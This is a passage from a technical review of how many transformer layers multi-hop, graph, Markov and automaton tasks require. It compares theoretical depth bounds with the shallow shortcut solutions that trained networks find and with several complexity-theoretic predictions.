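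The same concern applies to the graph experiments of Sanford and colleagues, who compared transformers with graph neural networks. Each layer of a graph neural network passes information only between neighbouring nodes, so $L$ layers can carry it at most $L$ edges. With 100,000 training examples, a transformer with 60 million parameters scored 98.0% on connectivity, and the best of three graph neural networks scored 94.4%. With 1,000 examples, the transformer scored 92.9%, lower than two of the graph neural networks. A pretrained model with 11 billion parameters scored 98.4% after further training on 1,000 examples.

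These results fit the theory that transformers can combine information from distant nodes in fewer layers. But a comparison between types of network doesn't show how many layers the transformers needed. A network can also reach high accuracy on typical graphs without a method that works on every graph, as the two-layer networks that failed on chains and cliques did.

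## Multi-hop questions over facts stored in the weights

In the k-hop and graph tasks, the prompt contains every link the network has to follow. When the facts are stored in the weights, the prompt leaves out the intermediate entities. For example, the question "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" doesn't name Jennifer's teacher.

That hinders pointer doubling. Suppose Jennifer's teacher is Robert. The question has no token for Robert, so no position can look up his teacher until the network has found Robert.

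Facts in the weights are also harder to reach than facts in the prompt, which attention can read at any layer. Facts from training are mostly in the feed-forward weights, and each layer's weights act only in that layer. If the network finds Robert in layer 5, a later layer must contain the facts about him.

A network could save layers by storing the result of every pair of relations, which would let it answer four-hop questions in two lookups. But with $R$ relations, it would need $R^2$ entries per person instead of $R$. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for networks that answer without writing out intermediate steps. Its constructions for $k$-hop questions about $N$ subjects use either vectors with on the order of $R^k \log N$ coordinates or a feed-forward part of width on the order of $NR$. For 16 relations and four hops, $R^k$ is 65,536. The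 constructions show that these sizes are enough, but smaller networks might also work.

Doubling can still work on stored facts if the prompt has a position for every intermediate result. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied a task that alternates $k$ permutations listed in the prompt with $k$ hidden ones that the network has to learn. The prompt has a separate token for each element of each listed permutation. One layer applies the hidden permutations at all these tokens, and $\log_2 k$ more layers combine the results (for $k$ a power of two). For $k = 8$, the total is four layers.

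### How much data each hop takes

Yao and colleagues trained networks on questions like the one about Jennifer. Their larger dataset has 500 people in five tiers of 100, and 20 relations that each link a person to a random member of the next tier. The smaller one has 250 people and 10 relations. The training text contained a profile listing all the facts about each person, and a sample of $k$-hop questions that all started from someone in the bottom tier. The test used different questions of the same kind.

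The networks had the smallest GPT-2 design, with 12 layers, and started from random weights. Yao and colleagues count the task as learned when average accuracy over three runs passes 80%, and the table shows the smallest number of training questions at which this happened.

| Relations | Hops | Possible questions | Questions needed | Accuracy | Accuracy at next smaller amount tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
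| 10 | 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 99.8% | – |
| 10 | 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 96.4% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% | – |
| 20 | 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 6.3% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of hops. Each extra hop multiplied it by four or five with 10 relations, and by ten with 20 relations. Three hop counts can't establish an exponential law, especially since the smallest sufficient amount for two hops is unknown. But the amount required clearly grows fast, even as it shrinks as a share of all possible questions.

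The amounts also depend on how long the networks trained. Most runs had 20,000 steps, and the four-hop runs on the larger dataset had 40,000. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024; a different Wang) trained far longer on two-hop questions. One network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on new questions had not passed 9.2%. That accuracy became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps, a delayed generalization known as grokking. Generalization came sooner with more training questions per fact. Some of the networks that failed in the table might therefore have succeeded with much longer training.

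To find out why the number of questions needed grows, Yao and colleagues restricted the first two relations in the larger dataset's four-hop questions. When each of those two had only one possible value, 20,000 questions were enough, and the number needed rose quickly as more values were allowed. They conclude that the main cause is the number of relation combinations rather than the number of facts in the chain. But the most restricted version may also be a shorter task. If the first two relations never change, the network can store where each of the 100 starting people ends up after two hops, which saves a lookup.

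### Starting with easier questions

A curriculum reduced the amount of data the same network needed. Yao and colleagues trained it first on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions, and finally four-hop ones. On the larger dataset, the network got every four-hop test question right after training on 100,000 four-hop questions, five times the base amount of 20,000. Without the curriculum, it needed 100 times the base amount.

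These figures leave out the easier questions, 32,000 with two hops and 100,000 with three. With those included, the curriculum used 232,000 questions instead of 2 million, a ninefold reduction rather than a twentyfold one. On the smaller dataset, it used 44,000 instead of 80,000 by the same count.

The order of the questions made a large difference. When the network trained on all three kinds at once, it still needed 2 million four-hop questions on the larger dataset. Mixing helped more on the smaller dataset, where 40,000 four-hop questions were enough.

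The curriculum also changed when the network learned each lookup. Without it, the lookups for the first three hops all appeared at around step 17,000, whereas the network trained with it learned the first lookup in the first stage and added the others in later stages. Learning one lookup at a time may be easier because a partly built chain already gives some right answers, while a network trained only on four-hop questions gets little benefit from a single correct lookup.

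### Layers used and layers needed

In preliminary experiments, Yao and colleagues also trained networks with 2 to 5 layers on the smaller dataset. Each task had just enough questions for a 12-layer network. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

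They see this as support for their theorem that depth must grow linearly with the number of hops, but whether it is depends on the accuracy cutoff. At 95%, two, three and four hops take 3, 4 and 5 layers, one more than the number of hops. At their own cutoff of 80%, the same tasks take 3, 4 and 4 layers, which equals $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil + 2$, the logarithmic formula for the k-hop task with its links in the prompt.

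Longer chains would distinguish the linear pattern from the logarithmic one. At eight hops, the linear pattern gives nine layers and the logarithmic one gives five. But if each extra hop kept multiplying the data requirement by four, eight hops would take about 20 million training questions even with only 10 relations. The depth prediction would therefore be hard to test without a curriculum.

Yao and colleagues intervened on a 12-layer network trained on 2 million four-hop questions, which showed more clearly how it works. They first used probes to find where its vectors identify the people along the chain. Only the last position before the answer held information about all of them.

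They then patched this position, one layer at a time, with the vector from another question. In each test, the two questions differed only in the person at one hop. When they differed at the first hop, patching lowered the probability of the correct answer most in layer 1 and had little effect in later layers. For the second hop, patching had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and for later hops the effect was in deeper layers.

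This is good causal evidence that the network looks up one person after another, but it doesn't show that the network has to. Twelve layers are enough for four lookups in a row, so the network doesn't need a method that uses fewer layers. The linear-depth theorem doesn't show that one-by-one lookup is necessary either, because at this size it allows even a single layer.

The dataset may also have encouraged this method. Every question starts in the bottom tier, so the network needs facts about people in the second tier only for the second hop, and so on. Each layer can therefore specialize in one tier, and no fact has to be stored twice. If the same fact could come up at any hop, a network that worked this way would need several copies of it, and storing results for pairs of relations might compare more favorably.

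One layer might in principle store all the answers. The smaller dataset has 500,000 possible four-hop questions with 50 possible answers each, which comes to less than 3 million bits, and one layer of the smallest GPT-2 has about 7 million weights. But the network would have to work out the answers to 420,000 questions it never saw in training. The depth sweep therefore measures how many layers help training find a rule that works on new questions, and it gives little evidence about how many layers could store the answers.

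### The same fact in two places

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same fact could serve in either hop. They trained an 8-layer network on a random graph of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. They set aside 5% of the facts, which appeared in training on their own but never as part of a two-hop question. The network eventually learned to answer new two-hop questions about the other facts, but it never combined two set-aside facts correctly, even after 2 million training steps.

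Interventions suggested that, after grokking, the lower layers found the intermediate entity by layer 5 and the layers above them looked up the second fact. The upper layers would therefore need their own copy of every fact used in the second hop, but training did not push the network to store the set-aside facts there. This would explain why, on questions that used those facts, the network still found the correct intermediate entity but could not complete the second hop.

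Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, found other evidence for two copies by measuring how the number of two-hop answers that networks could learn grew with network size. The results fit the idea that a network learns each fact twice when it answers directly, and once when it writes out the intermediate step. They tried to confirm this with probes but found no evidence for it. They also found settings in which very small networks memorized two-hop answers separately, although combining facts would have given better results.

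If the missing copy is the problem, the network should do better when its layers share weights. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, and the network slowly learned to combine the set-aside facts. Information still passed through eight layers, so depth can't explain the improvement. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues found the same contrast between an ordinary 8-layer network and a 4-layer block run twice.

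Changing the training data can also work. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the ordinary 8-layer design but showed the network every fact a second time, with a placeholder token that moved the fact to the position of a question's second hop. On a graph of 200 entities, the network then learned to combine set-aside facts perfectly. It failed when only the set-aside facts appeared in the new format, or when training included no two-hop questions. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects the set-aside facts to a method the network has learned on the others.

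This fits *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), which found that facts learned from one-hop questions don't easily carry over to multi-hop ones unless training includes matching queries. According to Venuto and Venuto, the models in that study could answer a two-hop question if its first fact had not appeared in two-hop questions during training, but not if its second fact hadn't.

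Sharing weights is not always enough. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared a network of eight different layers with one that ran four layers twice. It used only 2 two-hop sentences per fact, compared with 12.6 in Wang and colleagues' weight-sharing experiment. Neither network correctly answered more than 1.2% of questions about entities that had never appeared in a two-hop sentence.

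Zhang and Chen suggest that the second pass could not use the intermediate entity because the entity arrived in an unfamiliar form. They then built networks that turn the result of the first pass back into something close to an ordinary input token. Two of their three designs became almost perfect on these questions when trained only to predict answers. When those two had to predict every token, as language models do, one scored close to zero. The other succeeded at first but then declined, ending between 14% and 86% depending on the run.

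All of these networks apply eight layers in total, yet their accuracy on the same questions ranges from zero to nearly 100%. They differ in their training target and in how one hop passes its result to the next. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that networks with shared weights and a circuit that implements a general method learn new facts faster in some settings, but transfer their reasoning to other domains only to a limited extent.

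### Where data is the limit and where depth is

The 12-layer networks of Yao and colleagues were clearly limited by how well they learned from the available data. The same design failed when trained on 1 million four-hop questions but succeeded with 2 million, or with 100,000 after training on easier ones, so it had enough layers in every case.

Adding layers hardly reduced the amount of data needed. Yao and colleagues also trained the medium and large GPT-2 designs, which have 24 and 36 layers and are also wider. On the smaller dataset, both still needed 20,000 questions for three hops and 80,000 for four. With 8,000 three-hop questions, accuracy rose only from 12.6% with the small design to 13.9% with the medium and 22.0% with the large. These results come from single runs.

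Theory also gives a reason to treat data and depth as separate limits. Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved that learning their task only from examples with $k$ rounds requires data or computation that grows exponentially with $k$. The result covers learners that access the data only through noisy averages, an idealized version of gradient descent. Adding examples with fewer rounds reduces the growth to polynomial. Order $\log k$ layers are enough for the task, so the exponential growth does not come from a lack of layers.

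That bound doesn't apply directly to the experiments of Yao and colleagues, because their training text includes every individual fact. In the theoretical task, a network trained only on $k$-round examples never sees a hidden permutation on its own. The theory also predicts that mixing easy and hard examples works, but mixing hardly helped on Yao and colleagues' larger dataset. The theory and the experiments agree more closely on the value of presenting easier examples first.

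The experiments can't fully separate the effect of data from the effect of depth in networks with fewer than five layers. The 4-layer network that got 83% of four-hop questions right might have done better with more than 80,000 training questions, and many more were available. More data seems to have helped shallower networks too, since two-layer networks did better on four-hop questions than on three-hop questions, and the four-hop training set was four times as large.

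The two-layer network on two-hop questions is the clearest case of a depth limit. It had trained on 80% of all possible questions, so more data could hardly have helped, yet it got only 31% of the remaining ones right. A third layer raised this to 96%. In principle, two layers should be enough, because each can fetch a relation through attention and look up the next person in its feed-forward part. Training either couldn't find that solution or needed more than 20,000 steps to find it.

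## Shallow solutions: what trained networks found that the depth predictions missed

Trained networks sometimes need more layers than theory requires, as with two-hop questions over stored facts, but they also sometimes succeed with fewer than researchers expected. In those cases, the network may have found an algorithm that is right on every input and takes fewer steps than the known construction. It may instead use a rule that works only on inputs like those it trained on, such as the degree heuristic in graph connectivity. A wide network can also replace some of the steps with a large table of answers, which may have helped the shallow networks in the k-hop sweep.

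Researchers call all of these shortcuts. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut to an automaton as a series of networks, one for each string length, that are right on every input and whose depth grows more slowly than the length. Many other papers use the word for a misleading pattern in the data. A network could reach high accuracy on random test strings with either kind of shortcut.

### Matching the last k symbols

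In a Markov process of order $k$, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last $k$ symbols. In *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next symbol in strings from such processes. Each string came from a different random process, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the string itself. The natural method is to find earlier occurrences of the last $k$ symbols and count what came next. For example, the string *abaabbab* ends in *ab*. The two earlier occurrences of *ab* were followed by *a* and by *b*, so for $k = 2$ the estimated probability of each is 1/2.

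In the $k$-hop task, by contrast, the result of each lookup determines where the next one goes. Here the symbols to compare are always the last $k$, so the network can fetch them all at once. Any need for depth comes from the limit on how much one attention head can collect.

The first constructions used two layers with $k$ heads, one for each of the last $k$ positions. Earlier experiments seemed to confirm that a two-layer network needs $k$ heads. Edelman et al. reported that single-head networks did no better than a model that uses only the last symbol.

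Rajaraman and colleagues first showed that depth can replace the extra heads. Their construction uses only attention, without feed-forward blocks or normalization. In the first layer, each position combines its own symbol with the one before it. In the second, it adds the pair stored two places back, which gives it a window of four symbols. Each further layer doubles the window, and a final layer looks for matching windows.

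They give the total as $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ layers, which appears to leave out the final layer. For $k = 1$, the formula gives one layer, but their construction has two. The corrected count is $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1$, or five layers for $k = 8$.

The trained networks needed fewer layers than predicted. With long enough training, two layers came close to the best possible loss for orders up to 4, and three layers did so for orders up to 8, the highest tested. The networks had one head per layer and vectors of 16 to 64 numbers, and the strings used two symbols.

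These depths are also below a lower bound that Rajaraman and colleagues proved for attention-only networks. The bound depends on two assumptions about how the network works, rather than on an unproved conjecture. The first is that attention weights in every layer before the last depend only on positions, not on symbols. The second is that the last layer attends most strongly to exactly those places where all $k$ symbols match. With one head per layer, such a network fails if it has $1 + \log_2(k-2)$ layers or fewer, so two layers fail when $k \ge 4$ and three layers fail when $k \ge 6$. A two-layer network with $H$ heads in its first layer fails if $H \le k - 3$.

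The proof counts how many independent quantities a position can hold. Under the assumption, each head in the first layer adds one weighted sum of earlier symbols to the symbol already there, so a position holds at most $H + 1$ independent quantities. Picking out exact matches of $k$ binary symbols requires at least $k - 1$ of them. Another layer with one head can at most double the number a position holds.

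The trained networks don't contradict this theorem, because they had feed-forward parts and layer normalization.

### How normalization saves layers

One head can collect all $k$ symbols if it gives each position a different weight. Suppose $k = 2$, with weight 2 on the older symbol and weight 1 on the newer one. Adding up the weights for each letter turns *ab* into the vector $(2, 1)$. With weights that are powers of two, different sequences get different vectors, for the same reason that different binary numerals stand for different numbers.

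Comparing the vectors is the difficult part because attention scores are dot products, which are larger for longer vectors. The table compares each possible pair of earlier symbols with a current pair *ab*.

| Earlier pair | Vector | Score against *ab* | Score after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ab* | (2, 1) | 5 | 1.00 |
| *aa* | (3, 0) | 6 | 0.89 |
| *ba* | (1, 2) | 4 | 0.80 |
| *bb* | (0, 3) | 3 | 0.45 |

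Without normalization, *aa* scores higher than the correct match. Layer normalization, a standard part of transformers, can rescale all the vectors to the same length, so that an identical vector always scores highest.

Rajaraman and colleagues used this to prove that three layers with one head each are enough for any $k$. The first layer encodes the $k$ symbols up to and including the current one as a vector, the second encodes the $k$ symbols before the current one, and the third compares the two kinds of vector across positions.

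*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduced this to two layers by using a feed-forward part in place of one attention layer. The weights are now powers of three, so the oldest symbol gets about two thirds of the total and a simple threshold can pick it out. The feed-forward part subtracts that symbol and adds the current one, which turns the window before the current position into the window that ends there. For a binary alphabet, the vectors have 15 coordinates, which would fit into even the narrowest networks that Rajaraman and colleagues trained.

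Packing requires roughly $k$ extra bits of precision, which is easily manageable for eight symbols. Much higher orders would be hard to test anyway, because a random binary string of 1,024 symbols contains each possible sequence of ten symbols only about once.

Trained networks seem to use this method. *What One Cannot, Two Can* shows attention maps from a two-layer network trained on order-3 Markov chains. The first layer attends only to the three preceding symbols, with the most weight on the oldest, and the second attends to places where the last three symbols match. The paper also proves that gradient descent finds the solution, but only for order 1 and in a simplified network.

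A single layer would have to be much larger for long strings. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer that estimates order-3 probabilities accurately on strings of $T$ symbols must satisfy

$$2pH + dp + 2 \ge T/3,$$

where $p$ is the number of bits per number, $H$ the number of heads and $d$ the width. For 1,024 symbols, one head and 16-bit numbers, the minimum width is only about 20, so even this bound is weak at the lengths in the experiments.

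In the Markov case, the failed prediction was extrapolated from constructions showing that two layers with $k$ heads are enough. No one had shown that standard transformers need this design, but the failed training runs had made it look necessary.

### Automata learned with few layers

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. Each run used at most a million random strings of 100 symbols, and the network had to output the state after every symbol. Because training was unstable, they ran each setting 20 times. The table shows the smallest depth at which accuracy, averaged over all positions, reached 99%.

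| Automaton | States | Layers, best of 20 runs | Layers, median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Walker on nine places with a wall at each end | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Symmetries of a square | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Quaternion group | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| Even permutations of four objects (A4) | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| All permutations of four objects (S4) | 24 | 13 | more than 16 |
| Even permutations of five objects (A5) | 60 | 7 | 8 |
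| All permutations of five objects (S5) | 120 | 13 | 16 |

Trained networks can solve the walker task with two layers, the same depth as the construction by Liu and colleagues. They also seem to use a similar method. In a four-layer network, some first-layer heads attended evenly to the whole string, which is a way to count steps, and last-layer heads attended to the most recent visit to a wall.

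The other depths don't follow the division between solvable and non-solvable automata. A4 is solvable and is contained in A5, yet it took three more layers than A5. Liu and colleagues suggest that the states of a larger group may give the network more information per training example. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) calls it an open question when training favours shortcuts based on a group's structure over composing its elements in sequence or in a tree.

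Seven layers for A5 is also far fewer than the 16 that Merrill and Sabharwal's fit gives for 100 symbols. Part of the difference comes from scoring. Merrill and Sabharwal required 95% accuracy at the last position, whereas a network could average 99% over 100 positions and still get the last one wrong every time.

The inputs were also simpler. Liu and colleagues used only three different moves for A5, while the standard A5 task has 60. A table of every four-move sequence would need only 81 entries with three moves, but almost 13 million with 60. A network could use the smaller table to look up blocks of four moves in its first layer, then combine pairs of blocks in each later layer, which would cover 128 moves in six layers. The best six-layer network was already 98.8% accurate. Nobody has shown that it worked this way, as Liu and colleagues could interpret only a few of their simplest models.

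Larger tables could save more layers. Liu and colleagues point out that a wide enough network could process $T$ symbols in $\sqrt{T}$ layers, each applying $\sqrt{T}$ moves. For 100 symbols, each of the ten layers would need a table covering every sequence of ten moves. With three possible moves, that table has only 59,049 entries, but with 60 it is impractically large.

### Where these solutions break

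Parity shows the risk of relying on a lookup table. The known construction looks up the answer for each possible count of ones, but training can fill in only the counts that occur. On average, half of the training symbols were ones. A string of 100 such symbols has 80 or more ones only about once in 1.8 billion strings, so no training run was likely to include even one such string.

Liu and colleagues tested the parity networks on strings with other proportions of 1s. Accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from one half, and the networks had trouble with counts that were rare in training. We would expect this from a network that counts the 1s and then looks up the answer, but not from a network that switches its answer at every 1.

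Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training, for both parity and matching brackets. Shifting the position numbers at random during training reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy on both kinds of test. Transformers that wrote down each intermediate state and attended mainly to recent tokens did too.

The shallow solutions were also harder to learn when training revealed the state at only a small share of positions. In that setting, transformers could fail on S5, while LSTMs still learned it.

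In the parity row, the best two-layer run reached 99.8%, but the median run reached only 83%. This gap helps explain why other experiments found that small transformers couldn't learn parity, since a study with three runs per depth could easily have missed the two-layer solution.

These results contradict the intuition that 100 dependent steps should take roughly 100 layers, but they don't contradict any theorem. Combining moves in pairs takes seven layers for 100 symbols, and the claim that A5 needs growing depth doesn't give a minimum for any particular length.

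### Eighty hops from a short suffix

Kohli and colleagues also trained looped networks on longer questions about stored facts, each naming an entity and then a list of relations. They started with short lists and added longer ones only after the networks reached 95% accuracy on the current length.

In an early version of the experiment, networks trained on up to 40 hops were also very accurate at 80. One of them ran its four-layer block only four times, or 16 layers in total, so it would have had to follow an average of five hops per layer. Success on much longer inputs usually suggests that a network has learned a general method.

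To check this, Kohli and colleagues used activation patching on a 60-hop question, replacing one vector at a time with its counterpart from a random 60-hop question. Patching positions near the end of the list of relations changed the correct answer's lead over the others the most. The network was inferring the answer from the last few relations and hardly using the rest of the chain.

Missing facts can make a shallow solution possible. The graph that Kohli and colleagues used for two-hop questions has 2,000 entities, each with facts for about 20 of the 200 relations. A valid question can pass only through entities that have the next relation, which is about one in ten. The last relation can therefore be followed from about 200 entities, the last two from about 20, and the last three from about 2. In a graph like this, the last three or four relations almost determine the answer.

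When different facts lead to the same entity, the list of relations also narrows down the possible answers, though more slowly. Suppose there are 200 entities and each relation maps each entity to a randomly chosen one. For a fixed list of ten relations, only about 32 entities are possible answers, and for a list of 40, only about nine are.

A suffix rule works just as well on longer chains, because their last few relations look like those of shorter chains, so the 80-hop test couldn't expose it. Testing on longer strings had shown that the parity solution was fragile, but here testing on longer chains made a very limited rule look general.

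Kohli and colleagues then built a new graph of 200 entities in which each of the ten relations is a random permutation, so every entity has exactly one outgoing and one incoming fact for each relation. Any chain of relations can be followed from any entity, and two different starting entities never reach the same answer through the same chain. The last few relations don't rule out any of the 200 answers. Replacing a single relation anywhere in the chain changes the answer about 199 times out of 200.

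The new graph still allows a network to take a shortcut by combining the relations in a tree, since a permutation of 200 entities takes only about 1,245 bits to store and would easily fit in one vector. This algorithm would be exact and have logarithmic depth, so it would count as a real discovery if training found it.

The trained networks did much less than that. With six runs of the block (24 layers), they learned chains of up to 13 hops. With eight runs (32 layers), they learned chains of up to 16 hops, which is two layers per hop. A network whose number of runs varied between 2 and 8 during training learned chains of about 20 hops.

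More runs at test time let the networks follow longer chains, up to 17 hops for the network trained with six runs and 24 for the one trained with eight. The extra runs helped only networks trained with more than four runs. Too many runs lowered accuracy again, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The correct answer's lead grew with each run up to a peak and then shrank, and the peak was lower for longer chains.

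Some of this difference came from the training data, because the networks with more runs had also progressed to longer chains during training. When all the networks trained on chains of up to 12 hops, the six-run network reached 14 hops and the eight-run network reached 19.

Ordinary networks with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned longer chains than a four-layer one, but shorter chains than looped networks with the same total depth. The ordinary networks also didn't generalize to chains longer than those they had learned.

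These figures show what this training procedure achieved, not limits set by depth. One network took over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, then reached 19 with very little further training. Stopping the run earlier would have suggested a much lower limit. Results also varied widely between random seeds with a standard weight initialization.

A true 80-hop result would have contradicted the expectation that each hop takes at least one layer, but it would not have contradicted a theorem, because the linear lower bound for stored facts allows a single layer at this size. After Kohli and colleagues found the suffix rule, the result was no longer evidence against that expectation.

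### Tests that exclude shortcuts

The first requirement for a better test is that every step affects the answer. Experimenters can check this before training a network by changing one random link in each input and counting how often the correct answer changes. They can also measure how well a simple rule does. A table of the most common answer for each combination of the last three relations could have revealed the suffix problem without activation patching. For graph connectivity, they can try to predict the answer from the number of neighbours alone.

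Random inputs should also be hard on average, since most lower bounds guarantee only that some hard input exists. Uniformly random A5 strings meet this requirement if the usual conjecture is true. He and colleagues test small transformers on these strings, at lengths of 8 to 128 symbols, and use solvable groups as controls. Two of the control groups have 60 elements, the same number as A5.

A solvable control isn't necessarily easy for a particular network, though. He and colleagues trained four-layer models to write out the running product before answering. When the researchers erased these steps, accuracy fell to chance on every group, including the solvable ones. Fixed depth is enough for those groups in principle, but these models had learned to depend on the written steps.

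A larger alphabet makes tables of short sequences impractical, but it also makes the hops in the k-hop task longer. With 26 letters, 16 hops would cover about 400 places, so the 99-letter strings of the original sweep would be far too short. One practical approach is to enlarge the alphabet in stages, lengthening the strings to match, until the depth at which networks succeed stops changing.

Ideally, the networks would also be narrow enough for the lower bound to apply. For k-hop, that usually requires impractically long strings, so it is easier to repeat the depth sweep at several widths. If a wider network succeeds with fewer layers, the extra width is probably replacing some of the steps.

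The Markov task avoids this problem because its lower bound for attention-only networks holds at any width. The bound assumes that each layer has one head and that, in every layer but the last, attention depends only on position. It then rules out three layers at $k = 6$, and the corrected construction needs four. Theory therefore predicts an exact threshold of four layers, which is small enough to test. If a three-layer attention-only network succeeded, it would have to violate one of the bound's assumptions, for example by letting attention in the early layers depend on the symbols. Training the same network with normalization and feed-forward parts would then show how much of the depth saving comes from them.

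## Several theories compared, and tests on pretrained language models

The experiments so far each tested one or a few theories on tasks that suited them. Altabaa and colleagues applied seven theories to the same 19 tasks and compared the predictions with the results of small trained networks and large language models.

These predictions classify tasks as easy or hard, without giving a number of layers. Under each theory, a task is easy if a network of one fixed size could solve it at every input length, and hard otherwise. The theorems about growing depth are therefore used only to decide which class a task belongs to. Connectivity is hard because no fixed depth is enough (if the usual conjectures hold), while k-hop is easy for any fixed $k$, whether it takes three layers or thirty.

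### Seven theories and their scores

TC⁰, C-RASP and MPC were introduced earlier. AC⁰ is TC⁰ without the majority gates, so its circuits can't count. Star-free languages depend on the order of symbols but not on counting in cycles, which parity requires. BAPO ("bounded attention prefix oracle") measures how much information has to pass from the first part of the input to the rest. Of the seven theories, only sensitivity is about learning. It predicts that a task is hard to learn if flipping a random input bit often changes the answer.

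The tasks include simple functions of a bit string, such as majority and parity, and looking up the symbol at a given position. They also include binary addition, nested brackets, k-hop with one to three hops, and deciding whether a graph has a certain edge or path.

Altabaa and colleagues ran three experiments, the first two of which did not vary depth alone. In the first, every network had four layers, width 256 and four heads. Each trained on up to 65,536 examples of one input size, from 8 to 256, and was tested on new examples of that size. In the second, the networks trained on sizes 8 to 32 and had to generalize to size 256. These networks had 2, 4 or 8 layers, with widths of 64, 128 and 256 respectively, so depth and width changed together. The main results also cover only the best of 27 combinations of network size and position encoding.

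The third experiment used five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning switched off so that they had to answer directly. In all three experiments, a task counted as easy if the best network or model scored at least 90% at the largest size, on an accuracy scale where the best constant answer usually scores zero.

The table shows how many predictions matched the outcomes. For comparison, the last row, which isn't from the paper, adds a hypothetical theory that predicts every task is hard.

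| Theory | A task is easy if | Same input size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Language models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | it needs no counting | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | constant-depth circuits without majority gates solve it | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | constant-depth circuits with majority gates solve it | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | a fixed program of nested counts solves it | 16 | 13 | 12 |
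| MPC | a cluster solves it in a constant number of rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | a constant amount of information crosses any split of the input | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | few single-bit flips change the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Everything is hard | never | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP has the best score of the seven theories in each experiment, except on longer inputs, where Sensitivity scores higher with 5 out of 6. But the imaginary theory scores higher than TC⁰ and MPC in every experiment, and higher than all seven on the language models, which solved only two of the 17 tasks.

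Altabaa and colleagues conclude that "hard" predictions are much more accurate than "easy" ones. In the first experiment, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were right (85%), compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones (57%). Some of this gap exists because 11 of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard, so a "hard" prediction made at random would have been right 58% of the time, which is still well below 85%.

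Many "easy" predictions can fail because they depend on constructions that training may not find. Predictions based on TC⁰ are weaker still, because TC⁰ is only an upper limit on what fixed-depth transformers can solve.

### k-hop: one hop learned, three hops not

Under C-RASP, k-hop is hard even for one hop, because C-RASP programs can count tokens but can't look one up by its content. The four-layer networks learned one hop at every size up to 256 letters, and 5 of the 27 combinations in the second experiment generalized from 32 letters to 256. The networks solved two hops only on strings of eight letters and never solved three, so the abstract's claim of success on k-hop is true only of one hop.

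C-RASP is therefore credited with correct predictions at two and three hops, although the reason behind them had already failed at one hop. Without those two tasks, Star-free would rank above C-RASP in the first experiment, matching 15 of 17 outcomes instead of 14.

The one-hop result is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues that C-RASP programs match transformers layer for layer. The theorem covers transformers without position encodings, but the networks that generalized on one hop used relative position encodings, which encode the distance between tokens.

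Even where C-RASP can do lookups, it needs much larger programs. Altabaa and colleagues prove that one softmax attention head of width $m+2$ can find the right entry in a list of $2^m$ items, while a C-RASP program needs at least order $2^m/m$ separate counts. For a list of 1,024 items, a width of 12 is enough for the attention head, while the C-RASP program needs roughly 100 counts, ignoring an unspecified constant factor.

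The failures at two and three hops can't be due to too few layers, since the four-layer network of Sanford and colleagues was half as wide and made almost no errors on three hops.

A likelier cause is that the networks received too little feedback. Sanford and colleagues trained on an answer at every position, or about 18.6 million labelled answers for each hop count. Altabaa and colleagues labelled only the last position, so each of their runs processed 524,288 labelled answers, about 35 times fewer. They also trained each network on one hop count at a time, so it could not learn short chains before long ones.

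Another of their tasks supports this explanation. The networks failed to learn to tell whether a graph contains a given edge when only the final answer was labelled. When every edge in the list was labelled by whether it was the given edge, they learned the task at every size except 128 nodes, where the best run reached 87%. This version also put the question before the list, so the labels may not fully explain the improvement. Nobody has reported the same test for k-hop with these networks.

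### Parity and brackets

Star-free, AC⁰, C-RASP and Sensitivity all correctly predict that parity is hard. The first three do so because they rule out expressing parity on strings of unlimited length. But the networks failed on strings of eight bits, of which there are only 256. With the largest training set, a network processed each string about 2,000 times, and its accuracy on the training data was still between 50% and 59%. A network of this size is easily large enough to store 256 answers, so the limit on expressivity can't be the cause of the failure.

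Altabaa and colleagues think sensitivity comes closest to the right explanation. Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that for functions as sensitive as parity, good weight settings are isolated and sharp, which makes them hard to reach by training. But sensitivity does not explain why the networks also failed to learn the parity of just two or three bits at positions named in the input, since that task has low sensitivity.

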